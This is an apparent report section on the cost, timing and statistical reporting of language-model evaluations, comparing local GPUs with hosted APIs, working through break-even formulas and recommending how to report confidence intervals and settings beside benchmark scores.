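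### Agent tasks

Agents cost more because each step usually sends the whole history back to the model. Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 2,000 tokens, takes 40 steps, and adds 2,000 tokens to the history at each one. The requests grow from 2,000 tokens to 80,000 and total 1.64 million, which costs $6.56 at Claude Opus 5.5's input price. With caching, each token costs 1.25 times the normal price the first time it is sent and a twentieth of the normal price after that, so the total falls to $0.71. If the model writes 500 tokens per step, the output adds $0.40 with or without caching. Five runs of 500 tasks would cost about $17,400 without caching and $2,800 with it.

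Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input, so an agent that gets stuck and keeps trying can cost far more than one that succeeds quickly. Ndzomga reports a cost of $163 for 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or $3.26 per task. At that rate, five runs of 500 tasks would cost about $8,200. Batch discounts rarely help, because the agent needs the reply to one step before it can take the next, and Anthropic doesn't offer them for the agent sessions it hosts.

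Agents can also run up charges for hosting and tools. Anthropic charges 8 cents per hour for a hosted session, and both companies charge $10 per thousand web searches. These charges are small, but a task that needs expensive equipment can add much more. *InferenceBench* ran 15 agent configurations three times on each of four tasks, with an H100 reserved for two hours per attempt. That is 360 GPU-hours, or $720 at $2 per hour, excluding the tokens used by the agents' own models. Three attempts were often too few to give a clear result. On the throughput task, for example, the agent using GLM-5 averaged a 26-fold speedup with a standard error of nearly 13.

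### The cost of a new question

The best number of runs also depends on the cost of a new question, and much of that is people's time. Islam and colleagues generated their questions automatically but had experts solve and check a sample, which took about 24 minutes per problem. If an expert's time costs $50 per hour, checking one question costs $20. A 5,000-token answer from GPT-6.2 Sol costs 5 cents, so checking one question costs as much as 400 answers. With the variances of Zhou's median model, the formula then gives about 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Sol and about six for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose answers cost 20 cents each.

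## Measured comparisons of local and hosted evaluation

In 2026, several research teams ran the same test on local hardware and through an API and recorded the time or the cost. Most used different models for each, so their totals depend on both the model and where it ran.

### The same models on both routes

The exception is *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026), by Krupp, Banwari and colleagues, which tested whether response times could reveal how much energy a hosted model uses. The team needed models that it could also run itself, so it chose two small ones from Mistral, which sells access to them and publishes their weights. Each run used the same 100 prompts. The team did ten runs on each of six Nvidia GPUs, in batches of eight prompts, and ten runs through each of Mistral's free and paid APIs.

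The table gives results for the smaller model, Mistral-7B, on three of the GPUs and both APIs. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs, and the last column is the time per token.

| Where it ran | Time per run | Tokens per run | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 2,308 ± 8 s | 286,000 | 8.1 ms |
| H100 (PCIe version) | 1,820 ± 9 s | 328,000 | 5.6 ms |
| H200 | 1,559 ± 5 s | 328,000 | 4.8 ms |
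| Free API | 718 ± 44 s | 111,000 | 6.5 ms |
| Paid API | 727 ± 29 s | 111,000 | 6.6 ms |

The API finished a run in less than half the time of the fastest GPU, but it produced only about a third as many tokens, perhaps because Mistral adds its own instructions to each prompt or serves a slightly different version of the model. Per token, the API was faster than the older A100 and slower than the two newer GPUs. With the larger model, Mistral NeMo, the paid API took 6.6 milliseconds per token, while the newer GPUs took 6.1 to 7.1.

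Local run times varied by 0.3% to 1.4% between runs, compared with 4% to 6% for the APIs. Much of this difference probably comes from the random seed, which the team fixed on its own machines. The paper lists one token count for all the A100s and another for all the newer GPUs, so repeated local runs apparently produced the same answers. API answers varied in length by 5% to 6%, enough to explain most of the variation in API times. The exception was the free API for Mistral NeMo, whose times varied by 13% but whose answer lengths varied by only 3%, so server load probably caused most of that variation.

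Batches of eight also left most of each GPU's capacity unused. The H200 produced about 210 tokens per second. Patil got more than 6,000 from one H100 with a model of similar size, though with shorter answers and far more requests at once. All 100 prompts would probably have fit in memory together, and a run would then have taken a few minutes.

### Different models on each route

A laptop can be fast enough when the answers are short. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) compared five local and four commercial models on 34 political-science text-labeling tasks, such as judging a text's stance or tone. The local models ran on a MacBook with an M2 Pro chip and 32 gigabytes of memory. A typical task of 500 texts took about 5 minutes with Qwen3-30B-A3B, 7 minutes with Gemma 4 26B and 29 minutes with Gemma 4 31B. The commercial APIs took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds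 per text, or between 7 and 14 minutes for 500 texts sent one at a time.

Hilbig leaves the API times out of his speed chart because they depend on server load, queueing and network delays as well as the model's speed. The comparison would also mislead an evaluator because an API can handle many requests at once. Sending 20 requests in parallel would finish the 500 texts in under a minute, while the laptop has little spare capacity.

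The best commercial model for each task beat the best local one by an average of only 0.015 in F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The gap was about 0.05 on the most complex tasks. Labelling all 16,425 texts cost about $4 with GPT-5.4 nano and would cost about $71 with GPT-5.5 at the standard price. The same job would take 3 to 16 hours on the laptop, depending on the model.

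Hilbig also tried putting ten texts into one prompt. Unlike GPU batching, this changes what the model reads, so it is a different test. The combined prompts made the local models 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast, but on one task 72% of Gemma 4 26B's answers became unusable.

Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, tested whether models detect when automatic restructuring of Java code breaks the program. They used 226 known bugs and ran the open models on a Mac Mini with 64 gigabytes of memory. The table shows single runs, with requests sent one at a time.

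| Model | Route | Accuracy | Median time per answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | API | 93.8% | 2.7 s | 12 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | API | 99.6% | 7.5 s | 43 minutes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mac Mini | 80.5% | 13.6 s | 1.4 hours |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mac Mini | 96.5% | 69 s | 7.0 hours |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Mac Mini | 75.7% | 83 s | 38.4 hours |

The team reports that a run of GPT-5.4 cost $0.79 in tokens and that a run of GPT-OSS-20B would cost €0.31 on a Mac Mini rented at €0.22 per hour. Gemma was the only local model in the table more accurate than GPT-5.4, but its seven hours would cost €1.54 at the same hourly price, more than the GPT-5.4 run. GPT-5.4 had its reasoning switched off, which kept its answers short and cheap.

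Most of Qwen's 38 hours came from several requests that each took more than 23,000 seconds, or over six hours. If every request had taken the median time, the whole test would have taken about five hours. Gheyi and colleagues call their times and costs indicative. A time limit on each request would reduce the cost of such delays on a machine rented by the hour.

Comparing the total cost of two groups of models can mislead when the groups differ in size. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested 17 models as judges that choose the better of two answers to a question about roughly 100 hours of video. One pass over 630 pairs of answers cost $245.39 for the seven hosted models and $94.77 for the ten local ones, which took 23.7 hours on an H200 at $4 per hour. The average cost was about $35 per hosted model and $9.50 per local one.

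Several of the local models were very small and did no better than guessing. The most accurate local model, Gemma 4 26B, chose the better answer 59.7% of the time and cost $15.50. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got almost the same score through an API for $9.11, and Qwen 3.7 Flash reached 67.5% for $4.32. For every local model that did better than guessing, a hosted model matched its accuracy and was cheaper.

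*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on legal documents and timed the responses more carefully. The researchers gave models 123 contracts and asked whether each contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of 17 statements. They sent each model one request at a time from the same computer, without retries. They recorded the median and the 95th percentile of the response times (the time within which 95% of requests finish), counting failed requests in both. These are some of the medians and costs.

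| Model | Route | Accuracy | Median time per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | API | 82.5% | 1.6 s | $0.0014 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | API | 83.2% | 3.7 s | $0.0085 |
| GPT-6 Astra | API | 81.8% | 20.9 s | $0.0919 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | One local GPU | 74.2% | 86.9 s | $0.0537 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | One local GPU | 79.2% | 134.6 s | $0.0774 |

The local costs assume $2 per GPU-hour. Both Qwen models generated long reasoning before answering, and the smaller one reached its 32,768-token limit on six contracts without giving an answer.

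Most of the local cost comes from sending one request at a time. To match the price of Gemini 3.5 Flash, the GPU running the larger Qwen model would have to finish a contract every 2.4 seconds instead of every 139 seconds, a 57-fold speed-up. In Patil's tests, which used short prompts and answers, an H100 at full load produced roughly 40 times as many tokens per second as it could for a single request. Full batching would make the Qwen models much cheaper, but Gemini 3.5 Flash would probably still cost less.

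### What makes a comparison fair

Measuring the difference between local and hosted evaluation requires running the same model both ways, with the same number format and reasoning settings. In *Performance And Efficiency Comparison Between Self-Hosted LLMs And API Services* (2025), the benchmarking company STAC used a design of this kind, running two models on its own systems and through APIs under the same workload. It treated a third comparison, between an open model and a closed one of similar ability, as a separate question.

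The same model can give answers of different lengths when run locally and when hosted, as Mistral did, so time and cost per token are useful alongside the totals. A gap in accuracy may be the only sign that the host uses a different number format.

The number of simultaneous requests should also match, but the right number depends on the purpose. Sending one request at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did, measures how long one user waits for an answer, but without batching a local GPU looks slow and expensive. An evaluator planning a benchmark run needs the total time when each route handles as many requests as it can.

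A fair cost estimate for a local run covers the whole time the evaluator rents the machine. The costs in the legal study cover only the time spent answering, not loading the model or waiting between requests. The rental estimate in the refactoring study also leaves out set-up work and storage. The cost of a hosted run should include failed requests and retries.

Timings also need repeating. Krupp and colleagues spread their API runs over the day to capture busy periods, and STAC timed two API services repeatedly over days and weeks. Local timings can also vary. In *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026), Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues measured the time to first token on an A100 under 144 combinations of model, prompt length and load. In their least controlled tests, the standard deviation between repeats averaged 15.2% of the mean, so a 10% difference between two set-ups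 could easily be due to chance.

They reduced this to 2.2% by running the tests one after another with ten-second gaps, restarting the server for each prompt length and discarding the first 30 seconds of every run. They ran each test five times. They added these controls in cumulative stages, so the results don't show how much each one helped.

### Break-even for a machine that runs all month

Companies often ask how many tokens they would have to generate before their own GPU becomes cheaper than an API. The usual formula is:

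break-even tokens = GPU price per hour × billed hours / API price per token

Olympio and colleagues calculate the break-even point for an A100 that costs $3.07 per hour, or $2,241 for a full month of 730 hours. The GPU breaks even with an API at 3.7 billion tokens per month if the API charges $0.60 per million tokens, and at 14.9 billion if it charges $0.15. They put the GPU's capacity at 288 million tokens per month when it is busy 70% of the time, and conclude that token prices alone don't justify keeping one GPU running.

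That capacity is hard to reconcile with their speed measurements. It works out at about 157 tokens per second while the GPU is busy, but they measured 21 to 26 tokens per second for each of 200 simultaneous users, or more than 4,000 in total. At that speed, the GPU would produce between 7.6 and 9.8 billion tokens per month at 70% use. This is easily enough to break even against an API price of $0.60 per million tokens, just about enough at $0.30, and too little at $0.15. Their conclusion therefore holds for a lightly used GPU or a very cheap API, but not for a busy GPU in general.

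Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, considered buying the hardware instead. Their break-even is a length of time:

months = hardware price / (monthly API bill − monthly electricity cost)

The API bill is what the organisation would have paid for the tokens its hardware can produce in a month. The break-even time ranges from about ten days to almost six years. A $2,000 consumer GPU running a model with 32 billion weights pays for itself in 2.3 months compared with GPT-5, and in 0.3 months compared with Claude 4 Opus, which cost up to $75 per million tokens. A $240,000 cluster running the much larger Kimi K2 takes 69 months compared with GPT-5.

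These figures assume that the hardware runs at full speed throughout office hours and that its only costs are the purchase and the electricity. Pan and colleagues name staff and maintenance as the next costs to add. The payback time also depends heavily on the API price. If we repeat their calculation for the $2,000 GPU with the autumn 2026 prices of GPT-6 Luna, $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the payback time rises from 2.3 months to more than five years. They assume that this GPU generates 200 tokens per second, and batching could raise that considerably, which would shorten the payback time.

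How quickly local hardware pays for itself depends on token volume. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) estimates that consumer GPUs pay for themselves in less than four months at 30 million tokens per day. At one million tokens per day, that would take 30 times as long, or up to ten years. The paper's headline cost of $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens covers only electricity. Including the purchase price, spread over two years, raises it to between $0.02 and $0.09.

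Owning hardware pays off most for very large services. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which describes a conversational assistant, estimates that the assistant's traffic would cost about $6 million per year through a closed model's API and about $200,000 on the company's own machines. The lower figure excludes engineers and on-call staff, but the paper argues that including them would not close the gap.

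Break-even volumes such as these also don't show the idle time that Patil measured. At one request per second, the Mixtral model he tested cost more per token than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far stronger model. He recommends working out the request rate at which a company's own server becomes cheaper than the API. That rate depends on the model, the hardware and how long users will wait.

### Break-even for an evaluation

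Local hardware usually suits an evaluation better than it suits a continuous service. Evaluation work comes in bursts, so an evaluator can rent a GPU, keep its batches full and then return it, while a company serving customers has to keep its machines running at night.

The billed hours are then the time needed for the tokens plus the set-up time. We can turn the formula around to get the API price above which renting is cheaper:

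break-even API price = GPU price per hour × billed hours / tokens

The table applies this to our earlier example, in which a GPU costs $2 per hour and produces 2,000 tokens per second, and each answer is 5,000 tokens long. It adds half an hour of GPU time for set-up, and the last column also adds one hour of a person's time at $50.

| Job | Tokens | Billed hours | GPU cost | Break-even API price per million tokens | With one hour of staff time |
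|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, 1 run | 0.15 million | 0.52 | $1.04 | $6.94 | $340 |
| 500 questions, 1 run | 2.5 million | 0.85 | $1.69 | $0.68 | $20.68 |
| 500 questions, 5 runs | 12.5 million | 2.24 | $4.47 | $0.36 | $4.36 |
| 500 questions, 50 runs | 125 million | 17.9 | $35.72 | $0.29 | $0.69 |

Repeated runs make local evaluation more attractive, because the evaluator sets up the machine only once. If staff time is included, a single run of a small benchmark is nearly always cheaper through an API. Five runs of 500 questions are cheaper locally only if the API charges more than about $4 per million tokens for the same model, and few hosts charge that much for a model small enough to fit on one GPU. A team that tests models every week can reuse its scripts, so its staff cost per evaluation soon falls well below $50.

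Processing the same 12.5 million tokens on the A100 that runs all month would cost $179 per million if the GPU did nothing else. Most published break-even figures are for machines that run all month, so they are a poor guide for someone who runs evaluations occasionally. Evaluators who already have access to a university or company cluster may pay nothing extra for the GPU, though their runs may take time away from other users.

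If the evaluator can wait for results, this comparison should use the API's discounted batch price. That price is half the standard one, which halves the range in which renting a GPU is cheaper.

### What the price leaves out

A host can change a model without notice, but as Hilbig points out, anyone can keep a copy of an open model's weights and use exactly the same version years later. A saved copy helps when someone may want to repeat a test, but it is less useful for finding out what customers of a service get, because testing it would miss any faults or settings on the provider's servers.

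Local models also keep the data on the evaluator's own machine. Some texts that political scientists study come with rules that forbid sending them to another company. Evaluators with unpublished test questions may have a similar concern, because each hosted run gives the provider a copy of them. Knoop and Holtmann regard rented cloud machines as more private than an API but say the guarantees are limited.

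Closed models can only be evaluated through a hosted service. How much performance an evaluator loses by using only open models depends on the task. In the video test by Islam and Song, the best hosted model was right 75.4% of the time and the best local one 59.7%. In the refactoring test by Gheyi and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B on a Mac Mini beat GPT-5.4 by almost three points, though both scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

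Studies that compare an open model with a closed one often run the open model locally and the closed one through a hosted service. The open model's score depends partly on software and settings the evaluator chooses, while the provider chooses most of these for the closed model. Also running the open model through a well-tested host, even on only part of the benchmark, gives some idea of how much those choices affect its score.

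## What to report beside a score

Few published scores come with enough information to judge how reliable they are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure is approximate, because second reviewers re-read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first reviewers across the whole questionnaire. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and practice may have improved since 2024.

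Settings seem to be missing even more often than error bars. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 public results in one database. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The temperature was missing for 93.9% and the limit on answer length for 95.6%. Some of these settings may appear in the original documents, since many of the results came from leaderboards.

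In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Without the settings, it is hard to tell whether temperature, the length limit or chance caused a difference. The threshold is the same for every benchmark, so on small ones chance alone could often produce a difference above it.

### Leaderboards and evaluation software

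Some leaderboards now give more detail about cost than about uncertainty. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists each model's score with its cost, tokens and time per task, but has no column for uncertainty. On September 1, the top three models scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, or 485, 482 and 481 of the 500 tasks. A score that high has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a different set of similar tasks could easily change their order.

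The Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton University gives the total API cost on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. For agents with several runs, it also shows the lowest and highest scores, which it labels "confidence intervals". If run scores are spread symmetrically around an agent's average on those tasks, the range between the lowest and highest scores contains that average only 50% of the time with two runs, 75% with three, and 94% with five.

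In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing the average cost, time and output tokens per task for every model, along with how cached input affects the cost. Its methodology page also lists the number of questions and repeats for each benchmark.

Many teams report whatever their evaluation software prints. Inspect gives accuracy and a standard error by default, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics*. Users can ask for a 95% interval instead, and the manual recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong grades. lm-evaluation-harness also calculates standard errors unless the user turns them off, according to an older copy of its code that the user BayesTensor uploaded to Hugging Face. NVIDIA's software offers a 95% interval, calculated by resampling the grades 10,000 times. The same results could therefore appear as "71.6 ± 1.9" from a program that prints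 a standard error and "71.6 ± 3.8" from one that prints a 95% interval.

Inspect averages repeated answers to each question before calculating the standard error, so it doesn't count them as new questions. If the user turns this averaging off, the default metrics treat every answer as a separate observation, which would roughly halve Model A's standard error.

### Error bars in charts

In Stats for Evals' *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo of the Université de Montréal looks at the error bars AI companies publish. Scale AI, which runs several leaderboards, gives a mean plus or minus a number that it describes only as a "range". Epoch AI labels its bars as standard errors in only two of its chart views. The only report he found with clearly labelled 95% intervals came from METR, which tests the abilities of AI models.

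Anthropic labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that such error bars could show a standard error or an interval at any confidence level. Their size also depends on what the company resampled. Model A's standard error would be 0.3 points from resampling the answers within each question, 0.9 from resampling all the grades separately and 1.9 from resampling whole questions with their answers. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends the last method, called the cluster bootstrap.

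Arawjo wants charts to show 95% intervals. A bar of one standard error on each side contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but people tend to assume it almost certainly does. Miller proposes printing the standard error in parentheses beside each score in a table, which is compatible with Arawjo's proposal for charts. A standard error takes up little space, and on a large benchmark readers can use it to compute an interval at any confidence level. They can't do this on a small benchmark, because the right interval may be asymmetric.

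Readers who accept a difference as real only when there is a gap between two 95% intervals make the opposite mistake and miss some real differences. If a chart is meant to show which model is better, plotting the paired difference with its own 95% interval avoids both mistakes.

Arawjo also suggests replacing the sharp ends of error bars with a gradient. The bar would be solid across the 95% interval, then fade to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. He draws on experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), in which people judged differences more accurately from gradients than from ordinary bars.

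### A results table, column by column

The next table gives sample entries for Models A and B, using invented numbers. It is transposed to fit the page, so each row would be a column in a published table.

| Column | Model A (local) | Model B (hosted) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions graded | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Runs | 5 | 5 |
| Mean accuracy | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| Standard deviation across runs | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
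| 95% interval for accuracy on questions like these | 67.8% to 75.4% | 69.3% to 76.7% |
| Paired difference from Model A, with 95% interval | – | +1.4 points (−1.1 to 3.9) |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, limit of 32,768 tokens, seeds 1 to 5 | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort, limit of 32,768 tokens, no seed |
| Model version and test date | Weights of September 2, 2026; tested November 12 | Version of October 20, 2026; tested November 12 |
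| Number format | BF16 | Not disclosed |
| GPU or provider | One H100 | Developer's own API |
| Batch size or parallel requests | Up to 100 in vLLM | 50 |
| Input and output tokens | 0.5 million and 12.5 million | 0.5 million and 10 million |
| Wall-clock time | 2.2 hours, including 0.5 for set-up | 1.1 hours |
| Cost | 2.2 GPU-hours, $4.47 at $2 per hour | $101 at $2 and $10 per million tokens |

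Reports should ideally give both the number of questions graded and the total, since a three-point gap is about one question out of 30 but 300 out of 10,000. The *Jais 3* team removed 5.3% of the items in its Arabic benchmarks because three language models all judged them flawed, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores on the full sets. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect records a crash during scoring separately from a wrong answer, so a missing question may indicate a technical fault.

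The number of runs is of little use to readers unless they also know how the evaluator combined the results. According to SWE-rebench, a coding leaderboard, reporting only the best of several runs overstates a model's ability. Inspect, an evaluation framework, can average the answers to each question, take the most common result or take the best. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, five attempts give an expected score of 60% by the first method, 68% by the second and 99% by the third. Labeling the score a "mean" in the table tells readers that the evaluator used the first method.

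The standard deviation across runs helps readers tell ordinary variation from a change in the model. If someone repeats the test of Model A next month and gets 70.9%, the model may not have changed. But the standard deviation gives little information about how the model would score on other questions, so the interval needs its own column, with its confidence level and target. The Jais 3 team's 32-billion-weight model scored 76.7% on 100 long-document questions, and a note under the table identifies the 2.1 beside the score as the standard deviation across three runs. Without the note, readers might mistake it for the uncertainty in the model's score on questions of that kind, which is about 4 points.

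Readers usually can't calculate the paired difference themselves because they don't have the grades for each question. The UK AI Security Institute suggests checking whether two models' Inspect intervals overlap, but that check is too strict when both models answered the same questions. In the sample table, the difference column shows that Model B's lead could be zero on similar questions.

Decoding settings help readers separate differences between models from differences in how they were tested. Because a hosted model can change while keeping its name, the table also needs the exact model version and the test date. The version of the evaluation software can go in a note.

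Reporting the number format, GPU type and batch size lets others repeat a local test closely, and helps to explain small differences if they can't. The batch size is easy to miss because the "auto" setting in EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), a recent version of lm-evaluation-harness, picks the largest batch that fits on the GPU. The same command may therefore use different batch sizes on different GPUs. EleutherAI also notes that vLLM's output occasionally differs from that of Hugging Face's library. For a hosted model, the provider's name and the number of parallel requests replace these details, and "not disclosed" is a useful entry.

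Token counts are useful because anyone can multiply the 10 million output tokens by next year's price, whereas the $101 figure alone would soon be out of date. Wall-clock time is hard to interpret without the number of parallel requests, and GPU-hours without the type of GPU. Listing set-up time separately shows how much of the bill would not recur in a second test.

### When the extra columns are worth it

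Repeated runs can cost too much, particularly for agents. At the $1.29 per task that Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 5, one run over 500 tasks costs $645 and five cost more than $3,200. But an interval for accuracy on similar tasks needs only one run, because it is calculated from how grades vary between tasks. An evaluator who can afford only one run can leave the standard deviation across runs blank and still report everything else in the table.

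So many columns make a table unreadable in a paper that compares ten models on twenty benchmarks. Settings that are the same in every row can move to a note, and most of the others can go in a linked file. The older lm-evaluation-harness code already saves the batch size, seeds, date and code version with each result, so publishing that file takes almost no work. The number of questions, the interval and the paired difference are worth keeping in the main table, because readers need them to judge the ranking.

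Readers misread intervals, and an unlabelled error bar may be worse than none if people take a standard error for a 95% interval. But if the uncertainty is left out, 73.0% beside 71.6% looks like a clear win. A plain sentence helps more, such as "Model B scored higher, but this test is too small to show that it is better on similar questions."

Large gaps often need no significance test. No reasonable error bar would change Singh and Vempati's conclusion that models do better with a structured form than with the software's own commands. But when models solve about half of 30 questions, even a 15-point lead can be due to chance. Others may also reuse the score to compare the model with one whose score is closer, and they will need the error bar.

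### A short version for small teams

The report template for Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of benchmarks, is a good model for a small team. Its table lists accuracy, the published reference score, the difference between them, the number of questions, the standard error and the time. The dates, software versions, total tokens, approximate cost and commands to repeat the test go below the table. The template limits the test to the full dataset or $5 per model, whichever is cheaper. In the sample table, a model scores 60% on 100 questions, with a standard error of 4.9 points, against a reference score of 58%. That difference is too small for a test of that size to detect.

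A team with less time can put the essentials into one sentence. With invented details, and only the first run of Model A, it might read:

> Model A (weights of September 2, 2026) scored 71.2% on 500 questions in one run on November 12. The 95% Wilson interval for similar questions is 67.1% to 75.0%. The run used a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 32,768 tokens, in BF16 on one H100 with vLLM. It took 2.5 million output tokens and $1.69 of GPU time.

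For a hosted model, the provider's name and token prices replace the number format, GPU and GPU cost. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* also calls for the exact version of the evaluation software, the exact part of the benchmark used and a link to the code. The most useful addition after these is a file with the grade for every question, because anyone who tests another model on the same questions can then calculate the paired difference without paying to run Model A again.
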